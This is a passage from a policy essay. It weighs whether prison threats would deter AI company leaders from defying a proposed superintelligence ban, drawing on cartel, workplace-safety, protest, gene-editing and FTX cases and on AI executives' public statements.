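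The officials also searched US records for repeat offenders. They found no company or individual that was convicted of a cartel offence in the United States after 23 July 1999 and then joined another cartel that US authorities prosecuted. On that date, a court first sent a foreign citizen to prison for taking part in an international cartel. The finding contradicted Connor's *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), which reported widespread repeat offending in international cartels from 1990 to 2009.

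The disagreement is partly about definitions. Connor counted any company that had taken part in more than one cartel, anywhere in the world, even if the cartels overlapped in time. Werden and colleagues counted only those that joined a new one after a conviction. Their definition is closer to the usual meaning of reoffending, but it leaves out cases like that of the chemicals company Akzo Nobel. A US court sentenced one of its affiliates in July 2001 for one cartel, while another affiliate remained in a second until December. Because Akzo Nobel had joined the second cartel years earlier, this does not count as reoffending, but it does not show that deterrence worked either. The search also could not find cartels that remained secret, and it provides no evidence about the many executives who had never been caught.

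Connor (2008), in *The United States Department of Justice Antitrust Division's Cartel Enforcement*, found evidence that discovered cartels were becoming more numerous, larger and more harmful. Better detection might explain some of the increase, though he also found that the number of investigations had not risen much. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2014), he and the law professor Robert Lande later estimated that American sanctions were only 9% to 21% as large as they should be. They put the chance that a cartel would be caught and punished at 20% to 24%. At those odds, a penalty has to be worth four or five times the gain to make the offence unprofitable.

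Any such estimate depends on how bad one thinks prison is. In separate work with Joshua Davis, Lande valued a year in prison at $2 million and called the figure "unduly high". Werden and colleagues replied that some defendants had probably spent more than that on lawyers alone. They also objected to adding up the costs for a whole cartel, because a cartel can fail if fear of prison makes even one person in one important company refuse to take part.

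Even critics of the existing penalties accept that prison deters. Ginsburg and Wright (2014) argued that larger fines on companies would add little deterrence, but agreed with Hammond that jail was the greatest single deterrent to cartels. They had earlier suggested shorter sentences followed by a long ban from senior positions. Werden and colleagues thought even a lifetime ban might deter less than a year in prison.

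The sentences behind these claims were short. US courts sent 149 people to prison for cartel offences between July 1999 and late 2011, and only 58 of them received a year or more. The first foreign executive imprisoned, from the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, got four months. If prison did keep cartels out of the United States, it did so with sentences far shorter than 20 years.

Prison also made punishment more certain. Since 1993, the first company to confess to a cartel before investigators know of it has automatically escaped prosecution, along with employees who cooperate. An executive who fears prison therefore has a strong reason to confess before his partners do, and he knows they have the same reason. The earlier version of this leniency programme had attracted about one application a year. By 2011, investigations helped by such confessions accounted for over 90% of the fines imposed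 since 1996.

A company building a forbidden AI system would not need its rivals' cooperation, so no competitor could end the project by refusing to join or by confessing first. The same pressure could arise only among people inside the company or its suppliers. The cartel evidence is therefore better evidence that executives fear prison than that an AI ban would be as easy to enforce as a cartel ban.

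### South Korea's prison terms for workplace deaths

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, applies when a worker dies after the person running a business has neglected certain safety duties. The International Bar Association's *Country Updates* (2024) lists chief executives, presidents and chief safety officers among those who can be liable. The penalty is at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, then about $750,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Industrial accidents law now applicable to small businesses* (2024). A judge can choose the fine or suspend a prison sentence, so the one-year minimum does not guarantee time in prison.

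Most judges have been lenient. Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* reports that by August 2024, courts had convicted in all 22 cases decided at first instance but had sent only three chief executives to prison. The longest term was two years, for the head of Samgang S&C, where the newspaper reported that three workers had died within a year. South Korea's justice minister later blamed the many suspended sentences on a lack of sentencing guidelines, according to Bizhankook's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines*.

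After a fire at the battery maker Aricell killed 23 people, a court sentenced its chief executive to 15 years in prison, the heaviest term under the Act. An appeal court reduced the sentence to four years in April 2026, as Kang (2026) reported in *Outrage over sharp reduction in court sentence for executive*. Korean executives could learn from the case that a long sentence was possible but might be reduced on appeal. They also know that presidents have pardoned convicted business leaders.

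Courts have found it difficult to connect company leaders with deaths on the factory floor. In May 2026, Asia Business Daily described a series of acquittals and reduced sentences in which judges wanted proof that a leader's specific decisions or instructions had led to the accident. Three months earlier, a court had cleared the company Sampyo Industrial of violating the Act but given four lower-ranking officials suspended sentences for negligence, the newspaper reported. The Act's reach has nevertheless grown. It was extended to about 837,000 businesses with fewer than 50 employees in January 2024, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a small factory is still covered if the wider business has enough staff, as reported in The Financial News' *Exception under Serious Accidents Law* (2026).

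Companies have noticed the threat. The Financial News' *Increase in CEO Arrests Under Serious Accident Punishment Act* (2025) describes firms strengthening their response and investing in fire prevention. But soon after the Act took effect, safety staff complained in Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* that they were preparing documents to protect the chief executive instead of preventing accidents. A leader who fears prison can reduce his risk by making the workplace safer or by making himself harder to convict, and the second may be cheaper.

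The number of deaths does not show which response has been more common. Deaths at work fell 7.1%, from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, but the government declined to credit the Act, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun. Asia Business Daily reported before the law took effect that deaths in an older series, compiled on a different basis, had already fallen from 969 in 2016 to 882 in 2020. At the 20 largest construction companies, which have the most to fear from prosecutors, there were 33 deaths in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to figures on the website of the law firm Daeryun. In the first quarter of 2026, total workplace deaths reached a record low, but deaths in manufacturing rose by 79% (Kim, 2026, *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*).

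None of these totals separates the law's effect from changes in construction activity, technology or inspections. The two-year delay for small businesses lets researchers run a better test by comparing deaths in companies the Act covered with deaths in those it did not yet cover. That comparison could still understate the effect if small firms improved their safety early in anticipation of the law.

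South Korea's experience therefore shows that legislators can threaten chief executives with prison and that prosecutors can convict them, but not yet that the threat saves many lives. It is also an imperfect guide to an AI ban, because no employer wants a fatal accident and one who neglects safety may go years without having one, whereas a large AI project takes deliberate decisions and a great deal of money. Conviction should also be easier under the American bill, because prosecutors would not have to trace any harm back to the boss's orders.

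### Breaking the law for the company

Many corporate offenders are less selfish than the term "profit-motivated" suggests. The management scholars Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham use the term "unethical pro-organizational behavior" for conduct that violates laws or moral standards to help an organisation. For example, an employee might hide a product's defects to protect the firm and gain little personally. Umphress and Bingham argued that people who identify strongly with their employer, or feel they owe it something, may do this without thinking much about whether it is wrong.

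*Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* reports that managers interviewed about ethical choices at work seldom considered punishment when making them. When they did, they thought of offences such as embezzlement, bribery and employee theft, rather than crimes committed for the company. The threat of prison cannot influence people who do not see that their decision might be a crime. This may be less of a problem with an AI ban, because the head of a leading laboratory would almost certainly know about a law written to stop the laboratory's main project.

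Smith and colleagues found that obedience to authority affected managers' willingness to break the law, so some people who offend out of loyalty to their company would presumably stop if their superiors told them to. The threat of prison can therefore deter them indirectly, by frightening their superiors. But a chief executive answers only to a board, and one who thinks he serves humanity may not accept even the board's authority to stop him.

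## How people who break the law from conviction respond to punishment

A chief executive who puts his duty to humanity above his board resembles what Schafer (1971) called a "convictional criminal" in *The Concept of the Political Criminal*, a term roughly equivalent to "conviction offender". Such a person breaks the law because he is certain that his cause is just and that only a crime can advance it. He must also be acting for a community or an ideal, so the term covers an outlaw who robs the rich to relieve poverty but not a man who steals bread for his children.

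In Schafer's account, these offenders hold their beliefs calmly, may disapprove of ordinary crime, and agonise beforehand over whether to obey the law or serve the cause. Once they have acted, their conscience is clear, while a burglar may still feel guilty or fear arrest. Conscience restrained many of the managers in Paternoster and Simpson's study, but people who offend from conviction come to believe the crime is right, so the law has to rely on fear to deter them.

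Fear of punishment may not work well either. Unlike a thief, who needs secrecy, Schafer's offender often welcomes attention, because a dramatic crime publicizes the cause. Punishing him can make him a martyr and attract recruits. In Becker's rule, the loss from punishment, S, would then be smaller than one would expect from the sentence, and for someone who wants to be arrested it could even be a gain.

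Schafer offered no data, and his examples are mostly legendary outlaws, resistance fighters and counter-revolutionaries. The abstract of *Political Criminal*, a later book on the same type of offender, describes a moral conviction that "disregards personal gain or personal loss". If that is part of the definition, it excludes any believer whom prison frightened into obedience, and so partly settles in advance whether punishment deters believers. To answer that question, researchers have to look at what happened when governments treated believers more harshly.

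### Backlash in Northern Ireland

Criminologists call it backlash when a measure against an offence leads to more of it. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) looks for backlash after six measures that Britain took against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. It uses a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate how the risk of another attack changed after each measure. The risk should have fallen if the measure deterred people and risen if it provoked them.

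Terrorist attacks became more likely after three of six British measures to stop them in Northern Ireland, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The three were the internment of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals instead of political prisoners while making local police responsible for security, and the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no apparent effect. Attacks became less likely only after Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops.

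None of these measures was simply a longer prison sentence. The change in prisoners' status came closest, and it did produce martyrs. Ten republican prisoners died on hunger strike against it in 1981, and voters elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to Parliament during his strike. But the policy also changed policing, so the study cannot show which part caused the rise in attacks. Internment held people without trial, including many who had done nothing, which would cause resentment that convicting a guilty person might not. Motorman put soldiers into districts that republicans had barricaded. That made attacks physically harder to carry out, so the decline is weak evidence that anyone feared punishment.

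The republicans also had a community that shared their grievance and could replace whoever went to prison. The imprisoned head of an AI company might have many admirers, but few of them could raise the money and computing power to repeat his offence. A backlash like the one in Northern Ireland therefore seems unlikely after a prosecution under an AI ban, though angry colleagues or investors might still help him continue.

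Trager argues in *Deterring Terrorism* that governments can threaten the political goals of people who do not fear for themselves, disputing many scholars' conclusion that deterrence had no significant role against terrorists. For an AI leader, the equivalent would be a threat to close the project.

### Offers that make believers angrier

Becker's rule assumes that enough money or punishment will change anyone's decision, but some people refuse that trade. Psychologists call a value sacred to a person who will not give it up for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues studied such values among 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

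All of the participants opposed compromises such as giving up land or the refugees' right of return. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify such a compromise. This group, whom Ginges and colleagues called moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers and more than 80% of the refugees.

Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version required a painful concession. The second added a material reward, such as an American payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, the other side gave up something it held sacred, though this brought no material benefit.

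When the deal included a reward, people who were not absolutists became less hostile, as Becker would predict, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutists became less hostile when the other side made a sacrifice of its own. In that case, the odds of absolutist refugees feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half.

The experiment tested rewards, so it does not show that a threat of prison would backfire. It also measured feelings about imaginary deals, and none of the participants had the power to accept or reject one. A study from 2010 comes slightly closer to punishment because it involved sanctions, though it tested an offer to lift them. According to E-International Relations, Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included aid or relief from sanctions than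 when it did not.

How far this applies to AI leaders depends on whether they are pursuing an outcome or following a principle they hold sacred. Ginges and Atran later wrote of people who act on "principles rather than prospects". The mission-driven leader in the earlier calculation acts on prospects, and would give up if he thought inspectors were nearly certain to stop him. A leader who held the building of superintelligence sacred might carry on even then, and the chance of a pardon would not affect his decision. One way to tell them apart would be to ask whether the leader would be content for a careful rival to build it instead, as someone who cares about the outcome should be.

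The study also gives a reason to be careful about paying AI companies to stop, since an executive acting from conviction might take the money as an insult. He might accept a ban more readily if his rivals had to make the same sacrifice, as they would under a verified halt, but nobody has tested this on executives.

### Long sentences for climate protesters

Britain has recently imposed long prison sentences on non-violent offenders who acted from conviction. Just Stop Oil, a group that campaigned against new oil and gas projects, blocked roads and threw soup at a van Gogh painting. Light penalties did not stop the protesters. Policy Exchange's *The 'Just Stop Oil' protests* (2022) complained that police kept arresting the same people, that many of them wanted to be arrested, and that crowdfunding sometimes paid their fines.

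The penalties soon became much heavier. In June 2022 a new offence of causing a public nuisance, with a maximum sentence of ten years, came into force. A judge used it in April 2023 to imprison Morgan Trowland for three years for climbing a bridge above the M25, the motorway around London. In July 2024 another judge gave Just Stop Oil's co-founder, Roger Hallam, five years and four others four years each for conspiring to disrupt the M25. The group called these the harshest sentences for peaceful protest in England, according to ABC News' *British climate protesters who plotted highway shutdown given record harsh prison sentences*.

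Hallam and 15 others appealed. The Court of Appeal's *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025) records that their offences all took place between August and November 2022. That was before Trowland's sentence showed how severe the courts would be, so although these protesters knew they might go to prison, they could hardly have expected five years. The court reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and shortened five others, including Cressida Gethin's, which it cut to 30 months (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary*, 2025). It dismissed the other ten appeals.

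A better test came in August 2024, less than three weeks after Hallam's original sentence, when police in Manchester arrested Ella Ward and other activists who were planning to glue themselves to the airport's runway. Ward, who was 22 when she was sentenced, got 18 months, and others got up to 30. Her mother said in Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025) that Ward "knew the potential outcome". The recent news of record sentences did not deter this group, but nobody knows how many other sympathisers it deterred.

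*Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how the threat affects people. It analyses a survey of 1,375 people on the British mailing list of Extinction Rebellion, an older climate group that Hallam also helped to found. They answered questions about surveillance, arrests, fines and jail, and about their willingness to take part in lawful protest or in rule-breaking protest such as roadblocks.

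People who had already experienced such treatment were more willing to break the rules, and in the final model this experience predicted willingness better than attendance at past events did. Expecting such treatment had no significant direct link with either kind of protest, because it went with both more fear, which made people less willing to break the rules, and more anger and contempt, which made them more willing. People who had experienced it were slightly less afraid. Similarly, Extinction Rebellion's own reading of the results, *Repression Research*, says that the threat discourages some people who have never been arrested, while those who have been punished may become more determined.

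The survey cannot show that punishment caused the determination, because the most committed activists are also the most likely to get arrested and the researchers measured intentions only once. Only about 1% of those invited started the survey, and the sample excluded anyone the new laws had scared off the mailing list. The survey also provides little evidence about long sentences, since only 1% of respondents had been to jail.

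Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025, three weeks after the appeal judgment, that it would end its protests. In its statement, carried in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group claimed victory because stopping new oil and gas had become government policy. *Just Stop Oil was policed to extinction* (Rowlatt, 2025) attributed the end of the protests to the authorities. The sociologist Graeme Hayes was not surprised, saying in e-mc2.gr's *What next for climate activism* that such groups never last long, partly because their members exhaust themselves.

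The group's spokesperson, Mel Carrington, admitted to Index on Censorship that repression had an effect, because "all our most radical people are in prison". She was describing members who couldn't protest because they were locked up, which does not show that they had become afraid. She also said that civil injunctions could be as intimidating as prosecution because people feared losing their savings and jobs.

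Some other climate activists have turned to secret sabotage. This is a change of method for a protest movement, because it gives up the publicity that open arrest brings. A forbidden AI project would be secret from the start, and its leader would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### How an executive differs from a protester

Punishment's value as publicity, the strongest reason Schafer gives for its failure, hardly applies to an AI leader who is caught before his system works. When police carry a protester off a motorway, the pictures spread the message, which is much of the protest's purpose. The head of a secret laboratory could also use his trial to argue his case, but the arrest would have stopped him before he built superintelligence.

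An executive also has far better lawful options than protesters, who often turn to crime because they think petitions and elections have failed. The head of an AI company can lobby legislators, pay for a campaign to repeal the law, challenge it in court, work on permitted systems, or move abroad. Schafer's offender believes only a crime will serve the cause, and an executive with these alternatives would find that harder to believe. He would find it easier if he thought a rival would finish within months.

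Wealth can make prison more or less of a deterrent. An executive has more to lose than most activists, including a position that a criminal record could permanently end. The median age in the Extinction Rebellion survey was 63, so many of those people had little career left to risk. But rich defendants can hire the best lawyers, draw out a case for years and support their families while in prison. Good lawyers would also warn an executive early, which could deter him before he commits himself. His family could deter him too, though Ward's mother was both worried and proud.

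English courts may treat a protester's sincere motive as reducing their blame, but the Court of Appeal also accepts that strong beliefs can suggest a risk of further offending. Judges would face the same difficulty with a devoted AI leader, whose beliefs could lead to either a shorter sentence or a longer one.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

Scientists and entrepreneurs resemble AI executives more than protesters do, but the famous cases give a distorted picture. These cases are known because someone broke the law, so they omit everyone the law deterred, such as a researcher who abandoned a forbidden experiment for fear of prison. They therefore cannot show how often deterrence fails. They are useful mainly for showing what the offender expected. If he did not expect prison, his case does not show whether expecting it would have stopped him.

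In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had edited their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. He said in a video that families needed the technology and that he was "willing to take the criticism for them."

He knew that he was evading the rules. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy. A court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents. They had also arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Several American scientists had heard about the plan, and some tried to talk him out of it, but he went ahead.

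There is much less reason to think that he expected prison. He had offered to endure only criticism, the guidelines did not make embryo editing a crime, and no scientist had gone to prison for it. He hired an American publicist and recorded videos for the announcement, which suggests that he hoped to be famous, and he briefly was. The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, first praised the births as a breakthrough and then removed the article.

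In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine without a licence. Three years was the maximum unless a patient had suffered serious harm. The judges said that he and two colleagues had pursued fame and profit, while he said that he wanted to help families. Both could be true. Like Schafer's offender, he sought an audience, but unlike that offender he probably had not reckoned with the punishment. His case shows that guidelines without a clear penalty can fail to restrain an ambitious scientist, but it is little evidence of how well a law that explicitly threatens prison would work.

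In March 2021, China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Before that, more than 120 Chinese researchers had signed a letter calling the experiment crazy, and in March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries had proposed a moratorium on making gene-edited babies.

The famous cases leave out people who held back, such as the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who is little known outside genetics because he did not break the law. In 2019 he said publicly that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies, and he began experiments on human eggs. He also said that he would not start a pregnancy without official approval, and he did not go ahead after the health ministry called such work premature. He may have feared punishment, respected the regulator or been put off by how his colleagues treated He Jiankui.

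After his release in 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy for rare diseases. He said in 2023 that he had acted too quickly, but soon proposed research on editing embryos to protect people against Alzheimer's disease. This time he promised to seek official permission and not to implant any embryos. In 2024 he told the Japanese newspaper Mainichi that he had resumed work on discarded embryos within the rules, and that he was proud of what he had done for the families.

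Prison does not seem to have changed his goal, but he now claims to pursue it lawfully. Fear of a second sentence, close official attention, or the difficulty of finding a hospital willing to help him could explain that. In any case, he could turn to a permitted form of the same research. An AI ban that left no permitted form of the work would give a released executive less reason to obey.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's gambles

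Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and said he had gone into finance so that he could give his earnings away. His foundation gave money to research on the dangers of AI, and his companies invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because Alameda had been spending FTX customers' deposits. A year later a jury in New York convicted him of fraud and conspiracy.

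Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had been Sam Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified that he would accept a coin flip that destroyed the world on tails, as long as the world became more than twice as good on heads. She also said that he rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and thought the only moral rule was to do whatever produced the most good.

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a similar game, with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to, with some caveats. On average, each round increases the world's value by 2%, and ten rounds increase it by about 22%. But that average comes entirely from the roughly 1-in-840 chance that the world survives all ten rounds and becomes 1,024 times as valuable.

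A person who really reasons like this, like the mission-driven leader in the earlier calculation, would obey the law only if he thought he would almost certainly be stopped in time.

At the sentencing in March 2024, the judge, Lewis Kaplan, said that Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was criminal and regretted "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". On this view, Bankman-Fried knew that prison was possible but did not expect to go there. He could not plausibly have claimed ignorance of the law, since both his parents taught it at Stanford. Wire fraud, one of his crimes, already carried a maximum sentence of 20 years, the same as the proposed AI ban. The length of the sentence made little difference to him because he expected his investments to recover before anyone noticed that the money was missing.

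If his gambles had paid off, he could have replaced the customers' money and perhaps hidden the fraud for good. The leader of a forbidden AI project could likewise expect success to protect him.

Prosecutors and defence lawyers disagreed about why he did it. Prosecutors called his life one of "unmatched greed and hubris" and asked for 40 to 50 years in prison. They cited the expensive property in the Bahamas and the political donations he had made with customers' money. His lawyers asked for about six years and portrayed him as awkward, generous and uninterested in luxury. One of them, Marc Mukasey, told the court that he made decisions "with math in his head", without malice.

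Bankman-Fried supplied some of the best evidence for the prosecution's view. Shortly after FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him over messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He agreed that a lot of it had been, though not all, and later said he had not meant the messages for publication. His answer would fit Schafer's "pseudo-convictional" offender, who uses a cause to excuse selfish crimes. But he had planned to give money away since his student days, before he had any public reputation to protect.

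His spending does not settle the matter, because someone trying to change the world would also want political influence and famous friends. Kaplan concluded that he had wanted power and influence. Such ambition can serve both a person's vanity and his cause, and he may not know which matters more to him. The dispute matters less for deterrence than it seems to, because the same low estimate of the chance of getting caught would have tempted both a greedy man and a believer.

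Even after Sam Bankman-Fried was arrested and prison had become likely, the threat did not make him cautious. While on bail, he contacted a potential witness and gave some of Caroline Ellison's private writings to a reporter. Judge Lewis Kaplan found probable cause to believe that he had tried to tamper with witnesses, and jailed him before trial. His lawyers maintained that he was only defending his reputation.

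Judge Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years, and Bankman-Fried has since sought a pardon. Kaplan cited Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would bet the world on a coin flip, and said there was a real risk that he would do something very bad in the future. The sentence, Kaplan said, was meant partly to disable him from doing so for a long time. Kaplan relied on incapacitation because he did not trust the fear of prison to deter Bankman-Fried.

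## What AI leaders have said and done about stakes, rules and risk to themselves

Bankman-Fried's coin flip was a thought experiment, but some heads of AI companies describe their real work in similar terms. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10% to 20%, and he testified in 2026 that he feared a "Terminator outcome", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* He nevertheless runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. His rivals have expressed similar fears and also kept building AI, usually arguing that the world is safer with them in the race. The threat of prison may hardly weaken that motive in a leader who firmly believes the argument. But these leaders also have fortunes and investors, and most of them have asked governments to regulate them.

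### What they say is at stake

In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

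Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AI laboratories stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* That motive may explain some recent warnings, but Altman had no AI model to sell in 2015.

Amodei describes the benefits of AI as vividly as the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this would have a reason to keep developing AI even if every rival stopped.

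In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". That ability is one of the traits the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid, so a prosecutor could use the sentence if the bill became law. Amodei published the essay nine days after Sanders and Casar announced the bill, so the prospect of such a law did not make him more guarded, though the bill was then only a proposal and unlikely to pass.

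### Who they thought should control it

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit aim, and lost in May 2026. His lawsuit made the founders' private emails public.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He also wrote, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." The email was private, so Altman had no reason to impress the public, and it is fairly good evidence that he expected both to race and to obey the law. But no such regulation existed,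 so the promise was easy to make.

By September 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown otherwise. In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" He had worked closely with Altman for almost two years and was still unsure of Altman's motives, which a jury or regulator would find no easier to judge.

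This kind of suspicion has produced new companies. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, launched xAI in 2023. In each case the founders thought they would be more responsible than the company they distrusted, and their new company added a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors make a disaster more likely.

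In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A leader who cared only about the outcome should be content with such a promise. But the charter lets OpenAI decide whether a rival qualifies, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing for the lead.

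### The argument for staying in front

Anthropic's founders were very worried about AI but chose to build it. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company called this a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be among those at the frontier.

Amodei gave a fuller account on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said a careful company could start a "Race to the Top" by showing that safe practices work. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He denied that the strategy meant building safe AI before others could build unsafe AI, but conceded that the strategy works better for the company in the lead and that being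 ahead also speeds up the field.

This claim is more modest than saying that only Anthropic can be trusted. Huang once accused Amodei of holding the stronger view, saying "Dario thinks he's the only one who can build this safely". Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", The Indian Express reported. A leader who wants to influence other companies by example would defeat that purpose by running a secret, illegal project, since nobody could copy practices they did not know about. That reason to stay within the law would not apply to a leader who trusted nobody else to build the system.

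### Money and ordinary ambition

The companies' value rose greatly in 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then included his AI business, raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of nearly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, valuing it at around $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, WGCU reported, worth about $1.9 billion at that price. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote of bringing forth "an age of miracles" and warned investors of existential risks to humanity.

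The founders' sales do not prove that they work for money. Amodei wrote in January that he and his co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. He also said in September 2026 that going public that year would be "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety", as Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reported. By November, though, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors and might go public early in 2027.

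In 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, its co-founder Greg Brockman, now its president, asked himself in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry became public in January 2026 through Musk's lawsuit. It suggests that wanting to save the world and wanting a billion dollars can both influence the same decision.

Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI leaders' sincerity does not matter because commercial incentives shape what their companies do. Amodei had warned that such incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", and Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning that race while it prepared to sell shares.

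Ordinary motives, however, strengthen the threat of prison, because they give an executive more to lose. Taking his company public also gives the authorities more grounds to prosecute him. The chief executive of a listed American company must personally certify its financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report already faces up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose. Amodei accepted that legal risk when he listed Anthropic. If the company hid an illegal project that cost billions, he could hardly avoid misleading his shareholders as well.

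Shareholders would have more power to sue him than to stop him. Anthropic's founders kept just over half of the votes, according to Goel in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, so outside investors cannot outvote them.

### Calls for binding rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he did not want them to stop training. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

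The heads of the other large laboratories replied within hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis said the direction was correct. Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment. He had a business reason to be friendly, because Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres (International Business Times, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

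At the end of September several of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, in his second essay, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the training or release of dangerous models, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, according to the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

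David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Asking for rules did Anthropic no visible harm. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day of the second essay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, although they were recovering from a fall the week before. Altman proposed licences for powerful AI at the Senate hearing in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

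The requests are still some evidence that the leaders who made them would obey the law. Someone who planned to defy any law would have little reason to ask for one that embeds evaluators in the company, since they would make a secret project much harder to run. The companies have had difficulty keeping their promise in full, though. Thezvi reports that they have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access an employee has, in order to protect their intellectual property.

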